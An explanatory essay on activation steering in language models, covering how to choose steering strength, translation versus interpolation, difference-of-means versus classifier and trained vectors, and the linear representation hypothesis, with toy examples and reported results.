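*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) recommends first finding the largest α that doesn't cause an obvious breakdown, such as output that ignores the prompt. Among the values up to that maximum, the researcher then picks the one that brings out the concept most strongly while keeping the loss of quality below a set limit.

Raj set the limit using three standard tests, MMLU for academic knowledge, ARC-Challenge for science and HellaSwag for common sense. The permitted loss on each test was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval had to stay within it. If no coefficient both helped and met this condition, α stayed at 0. With a limit of 1 point, this happened in 32 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

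After fixing these settings, Raj tested them on new questions. The gains in behaviour held up almost perfectly, averaging 12.5 points on the validation questions and 12.4 on the test questions. The limits on side effects held up less well:

| Permitted loss | Settings with α ≠ 0 | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

To pass, a setting had to improve the behaviour and stay within the permitted loss. Some settings may have failed the 1-point limit because of sampling noise, since a confidence interval from 1,500 questions or fewer can easily be wider than 1 point.

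A limit does not prevent losses in abilities it doesn't cover. With the settings chosen for a 3-point limit, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used to choose the settings. This test used only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 of the 56 cases. The models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and the damage tended to grow with η.

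The test used to choose the settings matters too. Raj chose them with two-option questions, then had the models write free answers, which another model scored from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour. The sycophancy score moved as intended, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. But the hallucination score rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Someone who wants to change free text should therefore choose the settings on free text.

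Two comparisons help show that the vector itself causes an effect. Raj replaced each vector with random vectors of the same length, which barely changed the target behaviour on average. *From Behavior to Mechanism* also runs the same prompts with α = 0 and always picks the most probable next token, so random sampling can't cause the difference between outputs.

### Where to add the vector

Many researchers add the vector at every token the model generates. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared this with adding it only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four. They tested four models on safety, sentiment, politeness and two answer-formatting tasks, and picked the strength for each version on a separate tuning set.

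The short interventions often kept most of the effect and did less damage to general ability, although steering every token sometimes gave stronger control. In one example, the researchers steered only the last token of a request for drug-synthesis instructions. The model began its answer with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. Brief steering could also change the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning.

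The effect can last in two ways: later tokens can draw on the altered activation through attention, and the words already written become part of the text that the model continues. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't separate the two. Their main comparisons used only four strengths for plain vector addition, each ten times the previous one, so a finer search might narrow the gap between short and continuous steering.

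### Translation and interpolation

The two operations that researchers call "linear steering", adding to an activation and replacing it, differ in what they keep of the prompt. Let x be the activation that a prompt produces, and let h₀ and h₁ be the average activations without and with the property. *Translation* adds a multiple of the difference to x:

x′ = x + α(h₁ − h₀)

*Interpolation* replaces x with a point on the line between the averages:

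x′ = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁ = h₀ − th₀ + th₁ = h₀ + t(h₁ − h₀)

Both formulas add a multiple of the same vector, but translation adds it to x and interpolation adds it to h₀. Whenever α = t, the results differ by x − h₀, the difference between this prompt's activation and the average.

In the toy model from the first section, h₀ is (1, 2), h₁ is (4, 1), and the two prompts without the property produce (1, 1) and (1, 3). The operations move them as follows:

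| α or t | Translation, first prompt | Translation, second prompt | Interpolation, both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 2) |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 1.5) |
| 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 2) | (4, 1) |

Translation preserves the distance between the two prompts' activations, while interpolation replaces both with the same activation. Setting α = 0 in translation leaves the model unchanged, but interpolation replaces the activation with an average even at t = 0.

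Suppose the two prompts are restaurant complaints, one about cold soup and one about a slow waiter, and the vector runs from negative to positive sentiment. Translation keeps the part of each activation that represents the soup or the waiter, so the model may praise the right thing. Interpolation removes that part from the activation it replaces, but the model may still recover the subject because later layers can use the unchanged activations of other tokens.

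Topic steering usually calls for translation, because the model needs the content of the question as well as the added topic. In one of Ye and colleagues' sample successes, the model answers the question about feeling stuck by recommending a quiet break with a cat.

With personas, translation also adds to the effect of the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues steered models while putting up to 128 example answers in the prompt, and found that with positive steering, the model needed fewer examples to adopt the persona. Interpolation would have erased the examples' effect on the activation it replaced. But translation adds the same vector even when the prompt already has the property. In the toy model, α = 1 moves such a prompt's activation from (5, 1) to (8, 0), well past the average of (4, 1), where interpolation with t = 1 would put it.

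Interpolation suits experiments on the line between two averages, because the researcher knows exactly which point the model receives. Wurgaft and colleagues placed 50 points along the line between each pair of averages, such as those for Tuesday and Friday, and averaged the model's outputs over 16 prompts. *The Shape of Beliefs* uses translation for a similar purpose. To move a model's predictions from numbers around 300 to numbers around 500, it adds half the difference between the averages for 300 and 700 to each prompt's activation. The shifted activations are centred on the midpoint of the line, but individual ones land to either side of it.

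Some methods mix the two operations by interpolating between a prompt's own activation and an edited version of it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* compares its vectors with two such methods and notes that their mixing weight does not correspond directly to α.

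## Why use the difference of two means and not some other vector?

The formula h + αv works with any vector v, not only a difference of means. For example, v could be the weights of a classifier that separates the two sets of activations, the direction along which activations vary most, or a vector adjusted by gradient descent until the model writes the desired text. The difference of means takes the least computation of these. There are also several mathematical reasons to prefer it, but each depends on conditions that real activations may not meet.

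### What the subtraction removes

Activations in a language model are not centred on zero. The average activation at a layer is a long vector, so all activations there share a large offset. Jorgensen and colleagues write the activation of an example with the target property as

x = af + b + n

where f is the vector for the property, a is its strength in this example, b is the shared offset, and n is everything else about the example. If n averages out to zero over many independent examples, their mean approaches āf + b, where ā is the average strength. The mean over ordinary text is roughly b. Subtracting it leaves āf, the property's vector alone.

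Without the subtraction, the offset b can be much larger than the part of the average that represents the property. Suppose b is (40, 0, 0), fantasy stories add (0, 3, 0) and sports stories add (0, 0, 3). The two averages, (40, 3, 0) and (40, 0, 3), have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although the vectors for fantasy and sports are at right angles. This would explain why the raw averages for different genres in GPT-2-XL all gave the same list of words. Steering with a raw average would mostly add more offset. Each layer also rescales its input to a standard size, so a larger offset would leave a smaller share for the content of the prompt.

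In *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, a forum post that preceded the paper, ojorgensen (2023) guesses that models have such an offset because it helps them tell a weak feature from a strong one after rescaling. Without an offset, 0.5f and 5f point the same way, so rescaling them to the same length would make them identical. With an offset of (10, 0) and f = (0, 1), they become (10, 0.5) and (10, 5), which point about 3° and 27° away from the offset and so stay distinct. However, Jorgensen and colleagues found no sign that the strength of the offset at a layer predicts how much subtracting it helps there.

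Subtraction removes only what both sets contain in equal amounts. In the forum post's example, the average activation for sports stories has three parts: sports, stories in general, and the offset. Subtracting the average for ordinary text removes the offset but leaves the story part. In GPT-2-XL, the words closest to the resulting vector included "swirling", "clenched" and "flames". Subtracting the average for stories of several genres instead removes both unwanted parts, and the closest words then included "applause", "cheering" and "scoreboard".

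The same reasoning shows what happens when the two sets differ in a second property by accident. Let g be the vector for that property, q₁ the share of examples that have it in the target set, and q₀ the share in the contrast set. Then

μ₁ − μ₀ = āf + (q₁ − q₀)g

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the means of the target set and the contrast set. If 90% of the polite examples are long but only 40% of the rude ones are, the politeness vector contains half of the length vector. Steering towards politeness will then tend to make answers longer. Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't help. Random noise in a mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples, but the difference between 90% and 40% stays. Balancing the sets so that q₁ = q₀ removes it, as it did for White's smile vector.

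Subtracting "Hate" from "Love" deliberately brings in a second feature. The offset cancels, leaving love − hate. Unless love and hate are exact opposites in activation space, this vector adds one feature and removes another, and we can't tell from its effect on the text which change mattered. The post supports this account with word lists and single completions, which ojorgensen calls anecdotal. In one completion, steering GPT-2 Small with fantasy minus sports turned a story about a boy kicking a football into one about a magical creature at a lake.

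### Detecting a property and causing it

A classifier seems a natural source for a steering vector, because it finds the direction that best separates the two sets. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard statistical method, uses

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each set. Its entries measure how much each number in the activation varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. If the numbers vary equally and independently, Σ is σ²I, a multiple of the identity matrix, and w is (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ², which points the same way as the difference of means. Otherwise the two directions generally differ.

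Suppose a toy model stores two facts about a review, its sentiment s and its length n, in an activation (s + n, n). Sentiment averages 3 in positive reviews and 1 in negative ones. Length averages 5 in both. Within each set, s and n vary independently with variance 1. The means are then (8, 5) and (6, 5), so

v = μ₁ − μ₀ = (2, 0)

The first number has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1, because n contributes to both. With these values, the LDA formula gives

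w = (2, −2)

which is 45° away from v.

Subtracting the second number from the first removes the length and leaves s, so the second number helps the classifier even though it carries no information about sentiment by itself. If s and n follow normal distributions, a threshold along w labels 84% of reviews correctly, compared with 76% along v.

Steering gives a different ranking. The table starts from an average negative review and recovers its sentiment and length from the steered activation:

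| Vector added to (6, 5) | Result | Sentiment | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 5) | 1 | 5 |
| (2, 0), difference of means | (8, 5) | 3 | 5 |
| (2, −2), LDA vector | (8, 3) | 5 | 3 |
| (1, −1), half the LDA vector | (7, 4) | 3 | 4 |

Adding the difference of means to the average negative review gives the average positive review. The linear discriminant analysis (LDA) vector also changes the review's length, even when it is scaled to give the right sentiment. This happens because a classifier can put weight on any coordinate that helps it cancel noise, including length, and steering with the classifier's vector changes every coordinate that has weight.

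This doesn't prove that the difference of means is always the better steering vector. If the later layers of the toy model used only the first number minus the second, and ignored length, then (1, −1) would raise the sentiment as much as (2, 0) does while moving the activation less. The best vector for causing a property depends on what the later layers compute, which neither formula takes into account.

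LDA also needs far more data. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) computes vectors from 50 examples with a property and 50 without. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate of it from 100 examples has no inverse. The paper instead gets its classifier vector from gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to give each example's correct label a high probability. But with fewer examples than dimensions, many directions usually separate the two sets perfectly, so the resulting vector depends on the details of training.

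If such a classifier starts with all weights at zero and has equal numbers of positive and negative examples, its first step of gradient descent gives a multiple of the difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀. This is because the classifier initially gives every example a probability of one half, so the step adds each positive activation to the weights and subtracts each negative one, all scaled equally. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, observe that later steps can move the weights well away from this direction, especially when there are few examples.

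### Moving one set onto the other

Another argument treats steering as an attempt to make one set of activations look like the other. Adding v = μ₁ − μ₀ to every activation in the contrast set moves its mean to

μ₀ + (μ₁ − μ₀) = μ₁

Covariance depends only on how activations deviate from their mean, and adding a fixed vector leaves these deviations unchanged:

(x + v) − (μ₀ + v) = x − μ₀

If the two sets have the same covariance, the shifted set matches the target set in both mean and covariance. If both sets also follow normal distributions, those distributions are now the same, because a mean and a covariance determine a normal distribution.

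Translation also disturbs the activations as little as possible. Let T be any rule for moving activations that brings the mean of the contrast set to μ₁. Its average squared displacement satisfies

E‖T(x) − x‖² ≥ ‖E[T(x) − x]‖² = ‖v‖²

and the two sides are equal only if T moves every activation by exactly v. (E stands for the average over the set.)

When the covariances differ, translation leaves the spread wrong. Take activations with a single number. Without the property they are −1 and 1, with a mean of 0. With it they are 7 and 13, with a mean of 10. Adding 10 gives 9 and 11, which have the right mean but only a third of the right spread. The rule 10 + 3x would match both. With more dimensions, the equivalent is

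x′ = μ₁ + A(x − μ₀)

where the matrix A satisfies AΣ₀Aᵀ = Σ₁, and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariances of the contrast and target sets. Singh and colleagues (2024) analysed affine steering functions, the family of rules that multiply an activation by a matrix and add a vector. Translation is the special case in which the matrix leaves the activation as it is.

Even when steered activations match the target set's mean and covariance, their distribution can differ from the target's. If the activations without the property follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target activations are split evenly between 7 and 13, the rule 10 + 3x matches the target's mean and variance. But it puts 68% of the steered activations between 7 and 13, where the target set has none.

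Im and Li reach the difference of means by a related route. They take pairs of examples, one with the property and one without, and look for the vector u that brings each negative activation h₋ as close as possible to its positive partner h₊. Their measure is the average squared error, E‖h₊ − h₋ − u‖². If d is the difference within a pair and d̄ is the average difference, this splits into two parts:

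E‖d − u‖² = E‖d − d̄‖² + ‖d̄ − u‖²

The choice of u affects only the second part, which is zero when u = d̄. The average difference is therefore the best constant shift for any set of pairs with finite means.

The first part is the error that no constant shift can remove. If we pair the examples from the first section's toy model in order, the differences are (2, 0) and (4, −2), and their average is the steering vector (3, −1). Adding it reduces the mean squared error from 12 to 2. If the differences varied more around the same average, this vector would still be optimal but would leave a larger error. The theorem is also about distance in activation space, so it doesn't directly establish anything about the text the model writes.

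Nora Belrose's worst-case argument for the difference of means, v, concerns the intervention's effect on later layers. In a simple version, those layers detect the property through a score r · h, where r is an unknown vector. We assume only that examples with the property have a higher average score, which means r · v > 0. Adding αv with a positive α then raises the score by α(r · v) for every such r. No other direction has this guarantee. In the toy model of reviews, r = (1, 2) gives positive reviews a higher average score, since (1, 2) · (2, 0) = 2, but adding the LDA vector (2, −2) lowers the score by 2.

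The guarantee covers only the sign of the change. The effect may be small, other properties may change, and another vector may work better than the difference of means for a model's particular r. The guarantee also fails if the later layers don't use a linear score.

### Tests of four vectors

Im and Li compared the difference of means with a classifier's weights and with two vectors from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance. They applied PCA to the differences within pairs to get one vector and to the activations themselves to get the other.

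PCA can miss the property entirely, whether it is run on the differences between pairs or on the activations. PCA normally subtracts the mean first, so if every pair differs by exactly the same vector, this step removes the vector we want and leaves no variation to find a direction in. When PCA is run on the activations, it finds the direction in which they vary most, which may be unrelated to the property. When Im and Li plotted activations for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, the two sets separated along a line almost at right angles to the PCA vector of the differences.

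The tests used the 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and seven behaviours, including corrigibility, refusal and wealth-seeking. Each vector acted on the residual stream at layer 13. For multiple-choice questions, Im and Li selected a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 on separate validation questions. For free text, they used multipliers of 1 and −1, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. These are averages over the seven behaviours:

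| Vector | Steering towards the behaviour | Steering away from it | Difference in free-text rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 71% | 23% | 1.09 |
| Classifier | 56% | 33% | 1.65 |
| PCA of differences | 53% | 42% | −0.05 |
| PCA of activations | 53% | 45% | 0.24 |

Each percentage is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, so a good vector gives a high number in the first column and a low one in the second. The difference of means did best on all seven behaviours in both directions.

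The free-text results are less clear. The difference of means scored highest on four behaviours and the classifier on three. The classifier has the higher average because of corrigibility, where its rating difference was 7.58, compared with 2.28 for the difference of means. Without corrigibility, the difference of means averages 0.90 and the classifier 0.66.

The vectors in these tests differ in length as well as direction. Im and Li scaled both PCA vectors to length 1, and the classifier vector to the standard deviation of the activations along it. In their plots for corrigibility, the classifier vector points in a similar direction to the difference of means but is much shorter. The multipliers went no higher than 3, so a short vector may have been too weak to steer the model well. The results therefore support using the difference of means at its original length more clearly than they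 support its direction alone.

The length of the difference-of-means vector can also make steering worse. Im and Li looked separately at questions where the unsteered model already preferred the answer that shows the behaviour. On these questions, steering with the difference of means lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points (27 on average). The classifier vector raised it for all seven, by 8 points on average. Im and Li explain that the difference-of-means vector is built to move negative examples to positive ones, and their objective doesn't account for its effect on examples that are already positive. Adding the vector moves those examples past the positive average. A single vector can therefore improve the average result while making many individual answers worse.

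### Training the vector on the output

Im and Li's classifier is trained to sort activations. None of their four vectors is trained to change what the model writes, which is the purpose of steering. Subramani and colleagues did use gradient descent to train their 2022 sentence vectors on the model's output.

Newer methods usually learn from pairs of responses. Im and Li describe the method of Cao and colleagues (2024) as increasing the likelihood of a desired response relative to an undesired one. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes RePS, a method from Wu and colleagues (2025) that trains a vector so that adding it makes the model prefer a response containing the concept over a neutral one. RePS also trains the same vector so that removing the part of each activation that lies along it suppresses the concept. By contrast, the paper calls difference-in-means vectors "optimization-free".

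There is a simple reason to expect training to help. Let S(h) be a score for the desired output, such as the log-probability of a target response. For a small step along a vector u,

S(h + αu) ≈ S(h) + α(g · u)

where g, the gradient, records how the score responds to a small change in each number of the activation. Among vectors of a fixed length, the one that raises the score most points along g. The difference of means contains no information about g, so it can only match this direction if the model's later layers happen to respond most strongly to the same difference that separates the two sets.

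Training a vector can also include a penalty for side effects. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) trains vectors to make target responses likely and bases the penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A difference of means has no such penalty, so its user can limit side effects only by choosing better examples, another layer or a smaller α.

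Hewitt writes that difference-in-means vectors "don't work particularly well" compared with what gradient descent can achieve. According to Hewitt, trained vectors steer better while preserving text quality, and interfere less with other behaviours. Hewitt cites work by Cao and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues as evidence, along with another Hewitt note, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*. Its title distinguishes the form of an intervention, such as adding a vector, from the estimator that supplies the vector. If a difference-in-means vector steers poorly, the estimator may be at fault, and another vector might still work.

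Hewitt's result is compatible with Im and Li's finding that the difference of means beat three other vectors computed from activations, because Hewitt compares it with vectors trained on outputs. Training those vectors requires target responses and gradient descent through the model, while a difference of means requires only recorded activations and subtraction.

### Is a difference of means more natural?

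Regardless of how well it steers, the difference of means can be defended as more natural than a trained vector. It summarizes activations that the model produced, whereas a trained vector may rely on a quirk of the later layers and push the model into a state it would never reach by itself. According to Hewitt, Africa partly attributes the success of difference-in-means steering to this naturalness in the 2026 post *Some Intuitions on Steering Vectors*. Hewitt trained one vector to steer for four tasks at four different strengths, and a defender of the difference of means could dismiss that vector as unnatural.

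Hewitt grants the intuition some merit but sees no reason to call a difference of means more natural than a trained vector. Trained vectors steer better, and averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are themselves odd. Hewitt asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define it formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

The mean of a set of activations can be far from every activation in the set. If an activation has 4,096 numbers that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, its typical distance from the mean is √4096 = 64, and hardly any activation comes within 60. Real activations don't vary so independently, but the same can still be true of them. This affects interpolation, which uses the means and points between them, more than translation, which adds the difference between the means to an activation. Whether a translated activation resembles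 a natural one depends on how well the covariances and shapes of the two sets of activations match.

Better performance may be reason enough to choose a vector if the goal is only to change the output. But a researcher who wants to learn how a model represents sentiment needs a vector that reflects the model's ordinary computation, and the vector with the strongest effect may not. Belrose identifies one formal property that distinguishes the difference of means, but the argument assumes that later layers use a linear score, which is close to what Hewitt disputes.

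Another candidate is a neuron's output vector, which has a more literal claim to being natural because the model adds it to its own residual stream in normal use. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer multiplies its fixed output vector by its current activation and adds the result to the stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used these vectors for steering. They chose neurons by the texts that activate them and by what they contribute to the output, without labelled examples. In open models, the vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, which Shone and Dunlap define to include all steering vectors that need labelled examples. But a neuron adds its vector only in contexts that activate it, while a researcher who steers with it adds it regardless of context.

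## What does adding a fixed vector assume about representation space?

A researcher who adds the same vector to every activation, whatever the context, takes several things for granted. Depending on the purpose, linear steering can rest on any of these assumptions:

- (a) One direction serves all inputs. A vector that makes one answer more polite makes other answers more polite too.
- (b) A larger coefficient means more of the concept.
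- (c) Vectors for two concepts can be summed, and the sum produces both.
- (d) Ordinary distance reflects difference in meaning, so activations that lie far apart differ more in content than activations that lie close together.
- (e) Every point on the line is a state that the later layers can process.

No single use of steering needs all of them.

| Use | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Switching on one behaviour at a strength tested beforehand | (a), and (e) at that strength only |
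| Turning a behaviour up and down like a dial | (a), (b), and (e) over the whole range |
| Steering for two behaviours at once | (a), (c), and (e) at the sum |
| Comparing vectors by length or angle | (d) |
| Replacing an activation with points between two averages | (e) between the averages |

Researchers nevertheless tend to accept these assumptions together. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* observes that much work on steering implicitly relies on the linear representation hypothesis.

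### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space. Victor Veitch, who helped to formalize it, calls it "widely believed folk wisdom" in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* Veitch first asked whether it was true, but soon turned to what it meant, because researchers use the phrase for at least three different things.

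A formulation from 2022 describes an activation as a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah writes that this wording ran two claims together: that every feature is one-dimensional, and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considers mathematical linearity the more important of the two and keeps the name for it. Hewitt quotes its two tenets:

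- *Composition as addition*: the model represents the presence of a feature by adding that feature's vector. For feedback written in an informal style, it adds a "feedback" vector and an "informal" vector.
- *Intensity as scaling*: the length of the added vector represents how strong the feature is, or how confident the model is that it is present. If a text is probably about Monday but the reference is ambiguous, the Monday vector is shorter.

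Olah was responding to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024), which found circular representations of the days of the week. A circle can satisfy both tenets if each day has its own ray from a common origin. Moving from one day to another then means changing the angle, and a straight line between two days passes closer to the origin, where the intensity is lower. So linearity in Olah's sense doesn't guarantee that moving in a straight line from one concept to another preserves intensity.

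The tenets also describe how a model builds its activations. Steering further requires the later layers to respond to an added vector in the same orderly way.

### A formal version

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch made the hypothesis precise in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They connected three notions of linearity. In the subspace notion, word pairs that differ in a concept differ along a common direction. In the measurement notion, the concept can be measured with a linear formula, and in the intervention notion, adding a vector changes the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also describes these three notions.

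Their argument starts at the model's last step. Let λ be the final activation after rescaling, and let γ(y) be the row of the output matrix for token y. The probability of y is proportional to e raised to the power λ · γ(y). The softmax total cancels when we compare two words, so

log [p(queen) / p(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

Suppose that all male and female word pairs differ along one vector γ̄, so that γ(queen) − γ(king) = cγ̄ for some positive number c, and likewise for "woman" and "man". The right-hand side becomes c(λ · γ̄), so the sign of λ · γ̄ determines whether the model favours the female or the male word in each pair. Adding αu to the final activation changes the log ratio by αc(u · γ̄). For a given pair, this change is proportional to α and the same for every prompt.

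A good steering vector should also leave other concepts unchanged. Suppose the direction from male to female words is (1, 0), the direction from English to French words is (1, 1), and a representation's score on each concept is its dot product with that concept's direction. Adding (1, 0) raises the gender score by 1, but it also raises the French score by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender score by the same amount without changing the French score, since (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0. So in this example, the vector to add differs from the direction that separates male and female words.

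Park and colleagues remove this mismatch by changing coordinates. They define a *causal inner product*, a rule for lengths and angles under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the change as

λ′ = A⁻ᵀλ and γ′ = A(γ − γ₀)

where A is an invertible matrix and γ₀ is a constant vector. In the example, a suitable A has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). It turns the two word directions into (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the matching change to activations turns the steering vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). The steering vector and the gender direction now coincide.

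A difference of means can find the right vector without any of this, as long as the two sets of examples have the same average language score. Then (μ₁ − μ₀) · (1, 1) = 0, so adding μ₁ − μ₀ leaves the language score unchanged.

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the formal result covers only binary concepts that single-token pairs can express. Truthfulness, a common target of steering, has no such pairs. The derivation also applies only to the last activation, while most researchers add their vectors much earlier, before many more layers of attention and feed-forward computation.

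### What do length and distance mean?

The change of coordinates has an awkward consequence for assumption (d). The new scores are

λ′ · γ′ = λ · γ − λ · γ₀

The last term is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it and the output probabilities stay the same. But distances between activations change. For example, among the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3), the nearest neighbour of (0, 0) is (1, 0). If we multiply the first number of every activation by 10 and divide the first number of every word vector by 10, the model's predictions stay the same, but the nearest neighbour of (0, 0) becomes (0, 3).

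Steering with a difference of means doesn't depend on which linear coordinates describe the activations. The means change with the coordinates, so h + αv is still the same state, and straight lines stay straight. Lengths and cosine similarities do depend on the coordinates, and so do the choice of random vectors "of the same length" and any claim that one path between two activations is shorter than another. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in when two representations are equivalent.

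Euclidean length isn't entirely arbitrary, because layer normalization divides each activation by a quantity based on it. We therefore can't stretch coordinates freely inside the network and expect the same behaviour.

*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports sentiment vectors that reach lengths above 10,000 in Gemma-3 and about 1,150 in Qwen-3 but stay below 25 in Llama-3.2, although the models' activations have similar numbers of dimensions. The paper suggests that the larger scale may partly explain why Gemma-3 responds better to steering. But if Gemma-3's ordinary activations are longer by the same factor, its sentiment vectors are no stronger relative to them.

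In one set of experiments on 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the positive and negative activations were and how well steering worked.

Vectors of equal length can also differ greatly in effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared the function vector for a task with other vectors of the same length:

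| Vector | Normalized effect in Llama | Normalized effect in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the target task | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Comparison vectors | −0.316 to 0.085 | 0.175 to 0.665 |

The direction mattered a lot in Llama, but in Qwen three comparison vectors did better than the intended function vector, and only a random vector was clearly weaker. Without these comparisons, a researcher testing Qwen could easily have concluded that the function vector represented the task.

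### From log-odds to probability

The strongest case for assumptions (a) and (b) comes from log-odds. If a concept has probability p, its log-odds L are the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, and 5% to about −2.94.

Suppose the log-odds of a concept are a linear function of the activation:

L(h) = w · h + b

Steering then gives

L(h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v) + b = L(h) + kα

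where k = w · v. The change, kα, doesn't depend on h, so every prompt gets the same shift, and doubling α doubles it. To return to probabilities, we solve log[p/(1 − p)] = L₀ + kα for p, where L₀ is the log-odds before steering:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(L₀ + kα))

This is a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve. Its slope is kp(1 − p), so it is steepest at 50% and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%. With k = 2, two prompts that start at 5% and 50% respond as follows:

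| α | Log-odds, first prompt | Probability, first prompt | Probability, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4.94 | 0.7% | 11.9% |
| 0 | −2.94 | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | −0.94 | 28.0% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 1.06 | 74.2% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 3.06 | 95.5% | 99.8% |

Every step multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. But the probability for the first prompt rises by 23 percentage points with the first positive step, 46 with the next and 21 with the one after that. Steps that change the log-odds equally can therefore change the probability by very different amounts. If the effect on probability flattens out at high coefficients or varies between prompts, that isn't by itself evidence against linearity.

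If activations with and without the concept follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the log-odds are exactly linear, as the premise requires, and w is the weight vector from linear discriminant analysis. In the earlier toy model of restaurant reviews, v was (2, 0) and w was (2, −2), so k = 4. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, adding v to the average negative review raises the log-odds that it is positive from −2 to 2, and the probability from 12% to 88%.

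These are the odds an outside observer would assign after seeing the activation. They predict the model's text only if the later layers use the activation in the same way.

### Predicting persona changes

Bigelow and colleagues make that further assumption and test the result. In their account, a steering vector changes how strongly the model believes in a persona before it considers the prompt. Example answers in the prompt then supply evidence for the persona. Both contributions add up in log-odds:

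L = b + kα + gNˢ

Here b is the starting value, N is the number of example answers, g sets how much they count, and s is an exponent that makes later examples count for less. The model changes persona when L passes zero. With made-up values of b = −3, g = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the change takes 25 examples without steering. If steering adds 1.5 to L, it takes (1.5/0.6)² = 6.25, so seven examples are enough.

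The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to the average probability of answers that matched the persona, then predicted the averages for coefficients left out of the fit. Averaged over the personas, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for these probabilities and 0.97 for the number of examples at which the model changes persona. They found similar patterns in a sentiment task with shuffled labels, where the model had to learn the labels' new meanings from the prompt.

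The S-shape alone would be weak evidence, since a probability that rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 usually looks something like a sigmoid. The predictable rate at which steering and examples trade off is stronger evidence.

But the formula fits averages over many prompts, so it doesn't show that each prompt receives the same shift. The fits also cover only the coefficients over which the response rises steadily, from −3 to 3 for the first three personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Larger coefficients stop having the predicted effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent belief linearly only within part of its activation space. In some other models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, their vectors had no clear effect.

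### Does one direction serve every input?

If log-odds were linear and k were positive, steering would shift the log-odds in the intended direction for every prompt. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found several datasets where almost half the prompts shifted the opposite way. The assumption of a constant shift is wrong for those datasets, even where the average effect looks good.

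Some steering goals can't be achieved by adding a fixed vector. Suppose a model represents "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1, and we want it to give the opposite answer each time. We would have to add −2 to the first activation and 2 to the second. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* proposes adding a vector that depends linearly on the activation h, which in this example would be −2h. The method outperformed fixed vectors when steering required more complex changes, but needed more data on easy tasks.

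A compromise keeps the direction fixed and lets the strength vary:

h′ = h + (s · h)v

where the vector s determines how strongly to push a given activation. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, shows that a much-discussed piece of automated model editing has this form. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written a program that changed some of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B to stop it from getting stuck in loops on mathematics problems. The edit was equivalent to pushing activations along one direction by an amount that depended linearly on the activation. Training s improved the results further. So the direction worked across many inputs, but the amount each input needed differed.

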